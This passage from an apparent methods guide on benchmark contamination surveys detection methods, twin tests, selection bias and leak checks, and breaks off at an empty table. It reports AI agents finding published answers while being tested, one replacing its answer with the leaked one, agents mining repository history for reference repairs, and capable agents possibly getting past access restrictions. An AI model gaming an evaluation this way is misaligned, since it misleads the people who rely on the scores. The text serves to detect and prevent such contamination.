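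Translations are especially easy to miss. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that several problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 appeared in training data in Chinese. Some asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The Chinese versions shared almost no n-grams with the originals, but a language model judge identified them, and the developers kept them out of the training mix.

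A search report should therefore state what the method can detect. *K2-Horizon* notes that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *FLUX* (2026) describes an n-gram search that flagged 243 of about 62 million documents and calls the training data "contamination-free" after their removal. That search supports the narrower claim that the data contains few near-verbatim copies of the nine benchmarks it covered.

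A low recall for pairs doesn't necessarily mean a low recall for items. Recall per pair is the share of all duplicate pairs that a search finds. Recall per item is the share of affected test items for which it finds at least one duplicate. If an item has k duplicates and the search finds each with probability r, independently of the others, it flags the item with probability

1 − (1 − r)^k.

With r at 6.5%, the formula gives a 6.5% chance of detecting an item with one duplicate, 49% for an item with ten and 97% for an item with 50. The 6.5% that Spiesberger and colleagues report is a recall per pair, so it doesn't show that the best filter would miss 93.5% of affected problems. But the formula overestimates the chance of detection, because an item's duplicates may all be hard to find for the same reason. If all 50 are translations into Chinese, for example, an n-gram search will probably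 miss every one.

A search used for rescoring needs high recall per test item, since one match is enough to remove the item, but a search used for retraining needs high recall per pair, because the model can still learn from any duplicate left in the training data.

The makers can estimate both by planting known duplicates. They could take 100 test items, write a paraphrase, a translation and a more general version of each, mix these into the training data and count how many the search finds. They should test the retrieval step and the judge together, because a pair that retrieval misses never reaches the judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* cautions that artificial variants cover only some of the ways real duplicates arise, so recall on planted items may overstate recall on real ones.

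### Contamination or legitimate learning

Researchers agree that a copied test item with its answer is contamination, but they disagree on how to treat equivalent problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts any related material that could point the model to the right answer, including fragments of solutions and discussions of the question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) counts items that share only the structure of a test item as "partial contamination". Yang and colleagues use a narrower definition for their fine-tuning data. A training item counts only if it has the same meaning as the test item and tests the same thing, and related items written independently don't count.

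The narrow definition of contamination fits how people ordinarily think about learning. A programmer who recognizes that a question about a string of 0s and 1s is a largest-sum problem is using knowledge, not cheating. If every training item that taught the right method counted as contamination, a model could pass an uncontaminated test only by inventing the method itself.

When the training data contains equivalents of test problems, a benchmark score partly measures how well that data happens to cover the benchmark. Someone who reads the score as evidence of general reasoning will expect similar results on problems without such equivalents, and may be disappointed. Spiesberger and colleagues accept as valid the objection that developers could instead aim to include every common task in training, but want developers to say openly that their tests no longer keep training and test data strictly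 apart. They also doubt that filling the gaps between known examples, however well a model does it, is equivalent in practice to handling new kinds of problem.

Which definition to use depends on the claim being tested. The makers claim that the assistant judges support equally well for new publishers. The training pair about hospital beds is legitimate under this claim, because it teaches the assistant to calculate a reduction of a tenth, a skill that should carry over to the new publishers. A reworded report of the library vote, with an equivalent claim and its label, is contamination, because the assistant could remember the answer instead of finding the evidence in the new publisher's article. If the makers claimed instead that the assistant can handle calculations absent from its training, the hospital pair would also invalidate the item.

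A buyer may care only about how often the assistant will be right for its users. In that case, equivalent items are harmless if they are as common for the users' claims as for the test items. Half of the test items had equivalents in the example where the assistant was right on 90% of those items and 52% of the others. If half of the users' claims also have equivalents, 71% is a fair forecast. If only a tenth do, the assistant will be right about 56% of the time.

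## Judging independence when the training data is closed

If the base model's developer refuses to let the makers search its training data, the makers can still run the model on the 800 items from the eight held-out publishers and look for signs of earlier exposure. Such signs can be strong evidence that the items were in the training data, but finding none is weak evidence that they weren't.

### Completing a test item from its opening

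The simplest check is to give the model the first part of an item and see whether it writes the rest word for word. This assumes that a model that had not seen the item would rarely produce the same wording. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the share of problems that each model completed exactly.

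| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill can't explain this, because the prompts left out the end of each question. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen filled in the missing condition about powers equal to 2²⁴ and correctly answered 7, while Llama made up a different question.

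Some endings are easy to guess, so both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench exactly when given 80% of each problem. The evidence that Qwen saw the older problems in training is strong because Llama couldn't complete them and Qwen couldn't complete the newest ones. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern in Qwen3 models, which did well on shortened problems from MATH-500 but not on those from AIME 2025.

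A failure to complete an item is much less informative, because the model may have trained on the item without being able to recite it, or on a paraphrase or semantic duplicate.

### Random rewards and MATH-500

The Qwen result cast doubt on some surprising claims about reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the reward is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Several studies had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama models gained little or nothing.

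Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and considered whether the training helps Qwen retrieve memorized answers or whether Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. To test these explanations, they generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. On problems with five and ten steps, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

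They conclude that contamination is the main cause and rule out mathematical ability. The first conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully support the second. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems, and the new reward gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps only with competition problems. Shao and colleagues, who reported the effect earlier, proposed that reasoning in the form of computer code is such a habit.

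Part of the gain was also due to the prompt format. Qwen's base model scored much lower with the official chat format than without it, and training largely closed that gap. Researchers who claim that a training method improves reasoning should therefore test it on problems newer than the model and on models from more than one family.

### Mistaking date or style for membership

Membership inference means estimating whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One method, Min-K%, scores a text by averaging the natural log of the model's probabilities for the least likely k% of its tokens. A new text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and training on the text raises them, so a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. In a ten-token sentence with k = 20, the two least likely tokens might have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, which gives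 a score of −5.8. If training raised them to 0.05 and 0.1, the score would be −2.6.

The method requires access to token probabilities and a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. It also assumes that texts in the training data (members) and texts outside it (non-members) are otherwise alike. WikiMIA, a common test collection, violates this assumption because its members are Wikipedia texts about events before the models' cutoffs and its non-members are about later events. A method can therefore score well on WikiMIA by telling old topics from new ones.

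Das and colleagues exposed this with blind baselines, classifiers that try to separate the two groups without querying the model. *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, repeated the check. Its blind classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA. On texts from the training and validation portions of the Pile, which are much more alike, it was 49% to 52% accurate, or about chance.

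Membership inference also has little success when members and non-members are alike. *Excess Separability* cites results for models trained on one or two copies of some benchmark items, with other items from the same benchmarks as non-members. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.475 for one copy and 0.496 for two, no better than chance. Five similar methods scored between 0.461 and 0.530.

A high Min-K% score may only mean that a text is conventional or that its topic is familiar. A low score does little to rule out that the model trained on the text once or twice. If the makers compared their 800 items with articles from 2026, the names of new officials alone could be enough to tell the two groups apart. They should first train a blind classifier to separate the groups, and use membership inference only if it does no better than chance.

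### Testing whether the model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) avoids this problem by comparing a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders of the same items. The test assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark was compiled. If so, a model that never trained on the file should not tend to assign higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

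The tester joins the items into one long text, measures the probability that the model gives it, and repeats this for many shuffled versions. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme without contamination, is

p = (1 + shuffles with a higher probability than the published order) ÷ (1 + all shuffles).

If the makers try 99 shuffles and the model gives two of them a higher probability than the published order, then p = 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03. With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01, even if the model gives the published order the highest probability.

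Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into about 50 blocks. They compare the published order with the average of the shuffled orders in each block, then test whether the average difference across blocks is positive. This can give very small p-values without billions of shuffles.

They checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they deliberately trained on ten test sets. The method missed the three sets that appeared only once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

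Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline after correcting for the number of tests. They infer that the models are unlikely to have trained on most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times.

If the items are exchangeable, a low p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order. Items aren't exchangeable if they are numbered or if questions about the same paragraph are kept together, because any model may then assign the published order a higher probability. To detect such cases, Oren and colleagues used control models that couldn't have trained on the benchmarks, including one trained only on biomedical text. They excluded 14 of the 57 test files in the MMLU benchmark because the test flagged a control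 model on them.

The same caution applies to *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which ran the test on several open models and flagged all but one. One of the flagged datasets was XQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs.

A high p-value doesn't rule out that the training data contains paraphrases, copies in another order or items that entered one at a time. The test also requires the model's probabilities for long texts, which a developer may not make available.

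### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence that benchmark creators put in every file so that developers can find and remove the files before training. If a finished model can complete the string from its opening, the model almost certainly trained on a document containing it. That document may have been a discussion of the benchmark rather than the benchmark itself, so the tester should also check whether the model can complete the benchmark's items.

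If a model can't complete a benchmark's canary string, its training data may still contain the items, since people often copy questions without the rest of the file. The test also works only if authors added the string before publishing the benchmark. According to *Excess Separability*, BIG-bench has a canary string, but MATH and MMLU do not.

### Probing internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for traces of training in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate items the model may have trained on from reference items it hasn't. But the probe will use any difference between the two groups, including date and style.

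*Excess Separability* describes a probing method designed to discount such differences. It uses activations from the end of the question, before the answer, because later activations partly reflect whether the model can solve the item. It measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, since differences in wording are already present in the first layer. To estimate how much of this change comes from wording, it splits the reference items into two groups with different surface features and subtracts the change measured when the probe tells those groups apart. Finally, it shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" to see how large a result chance can produce.

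Simpler designs gave false alarms in simulations without contamination. One subtracted a blind classifier's accuracy from the probe's and gave false alarms in 3% to 99% of runs, depending on how many features the blind classifier used. Another assumed that differences in wording were equally detectable in every layer and gave false alarms in up to 72% of runs.

The corrected probe detected no contamination in four comparisons of Pile texts with two small models. Its result on WikiMIA was inconclusive because the blind classifier had already separated the groups.

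The most informative test used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated by inserting a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into the training data either 7 or 50 times. The blind classifier was only 51% to 52% accurate, so the inserted and withheld items were alike.

One of the probe's four tests gave a significant result (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies, not 50. The correction for wording also varied more between random splits than the shuffled results did, and including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

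The probe therefore failed to detect even 50 copies, although the item-order test had detected PIQA at that level with a p-value of practically zero. The study covers only one benchmark at these exposure levels, so another probe might work, but a negative result from this probe is not evidence of independence.

### Memorizing an item and gaining from it

None of these methods measures how much exposure raises a score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, for tests where a model must write out a solution instead of choosing one. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions.

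A single copy of the test in the training data made its solutions much easier for the models to predict. For almost all models, the loss fell below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate training on an uncontaminated corpus could reach with unlimited computing power, though that estimate is a long extrapolation from small models. But with ten copies or fewer, the share of problems solved stayed close to that of uncontaminated models. It jumped to nearly the maximum only at about 100 copies. A model can therefore retain a measurable trace of a test without scoring higher on it.

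When the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, the contaminated models solved practically none, so their gain depended on the exact original text. The fine-tuning experiments with semantic duplicates suggest that larger models may benefit more broadly from contamination.

Recited solutions were also sensitive to temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for those with ten copies or fewer. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong token can interrupt the recitation. A steep drop at higher temperatures is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but the study included no strong uncontaminated models, so it could not measure how far their scores would fall.

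Later training can hide contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but worsened them for models trained on more, probably because it made those models forget part of what they had memorized. The makers should therefore run their checks on the base model as well as on the assistant.

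The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies don't apply directly to large models. One hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model tested and about 20% for the smallest. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies.

The effect of having test data in the training data depends on whether the answers are included. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on data to which they had added one copy of several tests. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, F1 rose from 9.1 to 9.8 when they added only the texts, and to 11.5 when they also added the questions and answers. On sentiment analysis, adding the texts alone helped more. As they added more copies, scores on several tests rose, then began to fall at about ten copies.

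### Newly written twin tests

A twin test directly measures the gain from exposure. Researchers write new items that resemble an existing test as closely as possible, then compare a model's scores on both. A higher score on the old test suggests that the model benefited from something specific to the old items.

The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems that researchers commissioned in 2024 as a counterpart to the public benchmark GSM8K. According to *Excess Separability*, they matched the two sets by the share of problems people solved, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that gave higher probabilities to GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization partly explained the gaps.

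Matching the new items to the old ones in difficulty is the hardest part. Evaluators should give the new writers the original instructions, then have a single group of people solve a random mix of old and new items without knowing which is which. They can discard or replace new items until the solve rates and types of problem match. They can then use a blind classifier to check whether the two sets still differ in wording. They must not use the tested model's scores for matching, because that would remove the gap they want to measure.

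The makers could write 800 new claims about other articles by the same eight publishers. Suppose the assistant scores 71% on the old items and 66% on the new ones, while a model whose open training data contains neither set scores 60% and 58%. The new items seem about 2 points harder, so exposure might explain the other 3 points of the assistant's 5-point drop. With 800 items in each set, those 3 points could also be due to chance. The assistant's base model may have trained on all of these publishers' articles, so the comparison tests for exposure to the claims and labels, not to the articles.

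A gap can also arise because the model adapted to a benchmark's format rather than memorized its items. The lack of a gap is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on those particular items, but it doesn't prove that the model never trained on them. If training on related problems raised scores on the benchmark and its twin equally, comparing the two wouldn't reveal that benefit.

### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

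OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. Each task comes from a public code repository, and hidden tests check the model's repair. The audit found faulty tests and signs of exposure, which can affect scores in opposite directions.

Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features beyond those described. These faults lower the scores of models that solve the task as described. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed.

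To check whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the task description. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks and people reviewed the published examples.

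This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. But the audit doesn't estimate the overall rate of exposure or how many points exposure added to the models' scores. The models could also have learned the repairs from the repositories, without training on the benchmark.

Exposure can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software. A model without that information could have written a reasonable fix and still failed.

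OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and less serious signs of exposure. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken despite the lower exposure, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Ranking the evidence for independence

The table ranks the evidence that a developer or evaluator might offer for a test's independence from the training data, from strongest to weakest.

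| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the items after the developer froze the model | the training data can't contain these items | it may contain older equivalents |
| The developer's records cover every training stage, and outsiders can repeat the search | the data contains no copies of the kinds that the search can find | paraphrases, translations or missing records |
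| The model scores equally well on a closely matched twin | the score doesn't depend on the particular items | poor matching, or training that helped on both sets |
| The stated knowledge cutoff is earlier than the items | the developer believes that the data is older | wrong dates, or later material added in fine-tuning |
| A detector finds nothing, but has found known copies in a similar model | many copies of the same kind are unlikely | a few copies, or copies in another form |
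| A detector of unknown sensitivity finds nothing | almost nothing | any form of exposure |

Evidence that a model has seen the test can override a higher row. If the model recites long, unpredictable passages from the test, neither a stated training cutoff nor a report of a search that found no overlap can restore confidence in the test's independence.

The makers' articles from April 2025 onwards qualify for the first row if people also wrote the claims after the base model's release and the developer hasn't changed the model since. The 800 items from the eight other publishers don't qualify, because the base model may have trained on their articles. Without the developer's records, a matched twin is the best evidence the makers can get for those items.

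## Keeping the test independent during development and use

Even newly written test items can later lose their independence. The assistant's makers may use the scores to choose between versions of it. The assistant may also get the answers from another model or a person, or find them while taking the test.

### The best of 20 checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Suppose the makers score 20 checkpoints on the 800 items from the eight held-out publishers and keep the best. To isolate the effect of this choice, suppose all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 71%. Each measured score still differs from 71% by chance, with a standard error of

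√(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 800) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The best checkpoint would therefore score about 74%, or 3 points too high. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

1.87 × 1.6 × √(1 − ρ).

The errors are correlated because all the checkpoints answer the same items. If the items happen to be easy, every score is too high, but no checkpoint gains an advantage over the others. The table gives the expected excess in points.

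| Equally good checkpoints | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score usually finds a better one. Suppose their true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the errors are independent. The top scorer of 20 would then score 4.2 points above the group's average, but its true accuracy would be only 2.1 points above average. The makers should keep that checkpoint and measure its accuracy on other items.

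Choosing prompts or harnesses by their test scores introduces the same bias. It can also arise without any ranking, for example if someone reads the failed items and rewrites the prompt to fix them.

### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have chosen models by their ImageNet scores for years, and many feared that those scores had become meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original procedure to collect new test images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If repeated selection had caused the fall, later models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

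The harm was limited partly because the old test had 50,000 images, which makes the standard error about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. Image classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this gap further. Many transfer tests have only a few hundred items, so the ImageNet result is less reassuring for them.

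Selection can also distort a leaderboard when developers don't disclose it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few developers could test several variants privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. It identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high. The variants may well have differed in quality, but without the other 26 scores, readers can't tell how much of the winner's lead is real.

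The paper also estimates that additional Arena data can raise results on ArenaHard, a test built from similar material, by up to 112% in relative terms. This gain doesn't require any test items to leak. Having a lot of Arena data therefore changes the Arena from a test of transfer into something closer to an in-distribution test for that developer.

### Choosing a model for a new condition

Developers who choose settings by in-distribution scores may miss the model that transfers best, but choosing by OOD test scores makes that test part of development. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of image datasets that each contain several domains. It compared three ways to choose settings: by scores on new items from the training domains, by scores on training domains left out in turn, and by scores on the test domain itself.

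Earlier studies had chosen settings in different ways or hadn't explained how. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same rule for choosing settings and the same number of trials, none beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about a point on average. They concluded that a method for improving transfer is incomplete without such a rule.

The makers can apply the second rule without collecting new data. They already rotate which of the 12 publishers they leave out, so they can choose the number of training passes that gives the best average on the left-out publishers. They can then train on all 12 with that setting and use the eight other publishers only for the final test.

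If the makers also want a development set from outside the 12, they can use four of the eight publishers for development and the other four for the final test. New items from the development publishers wouldn't be enough for a final test, because the makers would have adapted the assistant to those publishers. The split reduces the final test from 800 items to 400, which raises the standard error from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

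The makers should decide in advance how often they may query the final set, ideally once, and record every query. If they change the assistant because of the result, the set becomes a development set, so they should keep at least one other final set in reserve, preferably from other publishers.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer more queries. A program scores each candidate on both the development set and the final set. If the scores differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the development score, which reveals very little about the final set. Otherwise it returns the final-set score with random noise added and deducts one query from a fixed budget.

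Suppose the threshold is about 3 points. If a candidate scores 73% on the development set and 72% on the final set, the reported score is 73%. If it scores 78% and 71%, the reported score is near 71%, a warning that the development score is too high.

For a transfer test, both sets must come from the same new condition. If the program compared in-distribution scores with out-of-distribution scores, the assistant's 13-point source drop would exceed the threshold every time and soon use up the budget. Because both sets share the same publishers, the method protects against fitting particular items but not against fitting those publishers. It also works best with large sets, because the noise that protects a small set can hide a difference of a point or two.

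### Harnesses that evolve on the test tasks

Some developers let a model improve an agent's harness automatically by repeatedly reading the agent's failures and rewriting the harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier studies reported final scores on the same benchmarks whose tests had guided the rewriting. They tried automatic rewriting with three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line. Average first-attempt success rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

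They then divided the tasks into 45 for evolution, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one didn't change and one lost 1.4. Wang, Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the test is too small to establish that. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success adds about 1.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 2 points.

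Using the benchmark's tests to pick a successful attempt out of five produced much larger gains, raising the average to 82.0%. That figure is a fair forecast only for users who have such tests. Adapting to feedback is legitimate when the feedback is part of the task. In 25 public games from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during each game raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. This is evidence that the model can adapt to a game as it plays, but not that a harness revised for one game would help in another.

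*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on 350 software repair tasks, reports a gain from evolving a harness on the same tasks used for the final score. With one model, success rose from 71.5% to 74.9%. The paper warns against treating the evolved harness as superior, because the other harnesses had no feedback from those tasks.

### Indirect routes

Developers often train a model on text written by another model, the teacher. If the teacher was trained on the test, it can pass on answers or close variants even though the test file never enters the student's training data. Suppose developers add 2,000 pairs written by a larger model released after the test. They should check the pairs for equivalents of the test items, and also train a version without the pairs. If only the version with the pairs does well on the test, but the two do equally well on newly written items, the teacher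 probably passed on something specific to the test.

People can also connect the two sides. A freelance writer might sell similar claims to both the makers and the base model's developer. Suppose the assistant scores 85% on the 100 test items by one writer and 69% on the other 700, or 71% overall. That writer's items may just be easier, so the makers should run an unrelated model on both groups to check. They should also ask the writer who else bought similar work.

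A grader can also depend on the tested model. If a related model grades the assistant's explanations of its judgments, the grader might accept mistakes it would make itself. Suppose it accepts 6% of the assistant's wrong answers but 2% of an unrelated model's. If both models are right 71% of the time, this would give the assistant an unearned advantage of about 1.2 points. The problem is worse if the same grader provided rewards during training, because the assistant may have learned to satisfy that grader.

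Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the model's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. This doesn't prove the grades were biased, but human graders should regrade a sample of responses from Opus 4.6 and an unrelated model, without knowing which model wrote each response.

### Answers on the web

An agent with a search tool can find a published test while taking it, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues call search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), they logged the sources that three agents retrieved for questions from three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found copies of the dataset with its answers for about 3% of the questions, and one agent replaced its own answer with the published one.

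Affected questions may be easier or harder than the others, so Han and colleagues also blocked the website that hosted the copies and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole benchmark is only about half a point. On the science benchmark GPQA, agents did no better on affected questions than on the others, but blocking the site still lowered one agent's accuracy on those questions, an effect the first comparison had missed.

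Their detector recognized a copy only if it was on one hosting site and its address contained the benchmark's name. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also examined the content of pages that agents opened. On the medical benchmark MedMCQA, an agent found 507 of the 2,089 questions together with their answers. It answered about 95% of these correctly. Excluding them lowers its score from about 87% to 85%.

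Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated the agent's score by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between its overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions with no sign of contamination. Even a suspicious web address in the search results counted as a sign. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most 2 points of the difference. The rest could easily be because the questions with no sign of contamination were harder.

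Frequent exposure doesn't always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so there was little room for a gain. Another agent, Valyu, opened no such pages for those questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources. But its leakage rate was 78% on questions derived from medical research articles.

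Finding the source article is legitimate in some tasks. The makers' assistant, for example, is supposed to fetch the cited article, but finding a page that lists the claim with its label would contaminate the test.

### Search limited by date

Evaluators sometimes test a system's forecasts of events that have already happened, and limit its web searches to pages from before a certain date so that it can't look up the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 390 questions. At least one retrieved page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. Retrieved pages allowed a strong inference about the answer for 71% and 81% of the questions, respectively.

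Some pages had been online before the cutoff date but had later additions, and others had old text beside a list of current articles. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* had already described both problems. Dates could also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an outcome, such as when a list of conflicts up to 2025 doesn't include the war in question.

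To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a model either pages without later information or pages with strong leaks. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with leaks. All 93 questions had a leaked answer available, so the difference shows how much leaks can help but doesn't measure how much they inflate a typical evaluation. The same model also judged which pages contained leaks, although its judgments agreed fairly well with people's.

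Stricter filters reduce the problem but may not remove it. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. If a system read 50 results per question and leaks occurred independently, about half the questions would still have at least one leak.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a frozen copy of the web from before the date, but they didn't test it. The search ranking should be equally old, because a current search engine may favor pages that later events made important. The makers can give the assistant a frozen copy of the publishers' archives that contains the cited articles but not the test file.

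### Answers in a repository's history

A software benchmark task usually starts from an old version of a code repository, and the reference repair comes from a later version. If the test environment still contains the repository's later history, an agent can find the repair there.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found this fault in the public environments of SWE-Bench-Pro and estimated that it raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* describes the same fault in a multilingual benchmark, where an earlier cleanup had covered only the Python repositories. Removing the later history from 300 tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. None of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards. Since the effect differs between models, evaluators can't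 correct old scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the evaluators instead forbid web retrieval and commands that inspect the history. Where they can't disable those commands, they search the log after each run and count a success as a failure if the agent used one. This can penalize an agent that looked at the history but found nothing useful. Deleting the later history is safer because the agent then has nothing to find.

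### Checking a run

Blocking known sources isn't enough, because people copy tests to new places. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may get past simple access restrictions or encryption. They leave open whether a model that knows it is being tested becomes better at finding the answers. An evaluator should therefore combine several checks:

1. Before the run, remove the answers, the scoring files and any later history from everything the agent can reach. Search the frozen archive for the test items.
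2. During the run, record every query, result, opened page and command.
3. Afterwards, search the record for the test's name and the wording of its items. Have a model look for less obvious leaks and people review what it flags, along with a sample of what it doesn't.
4. Remove the source of each leak and run the affected items again.
5. Report the original score, the corrected score and the number of affected items.

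Running the affected items again can be fairer than counting them all as wrong. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require web searches. An improved check flagged 11 questions that a multi-agent system had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran these questions again, the system still answered eight of them correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points. Anthropic reports a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which only five of 11 answers remained correct.

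Searching can also expose a private test. An agent that types a test question into a public search engine discloses it to the engine's operator, and published logs may later spread it. For private items, the frozen archive should therefore run on the evaluator's own computers.

### A custody record

To show that a test remained independent, its makers need a custody record, which is a dated account of everyone who had access to the test. The table shows an invented example for a final set of 400 items from four publishers.

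| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
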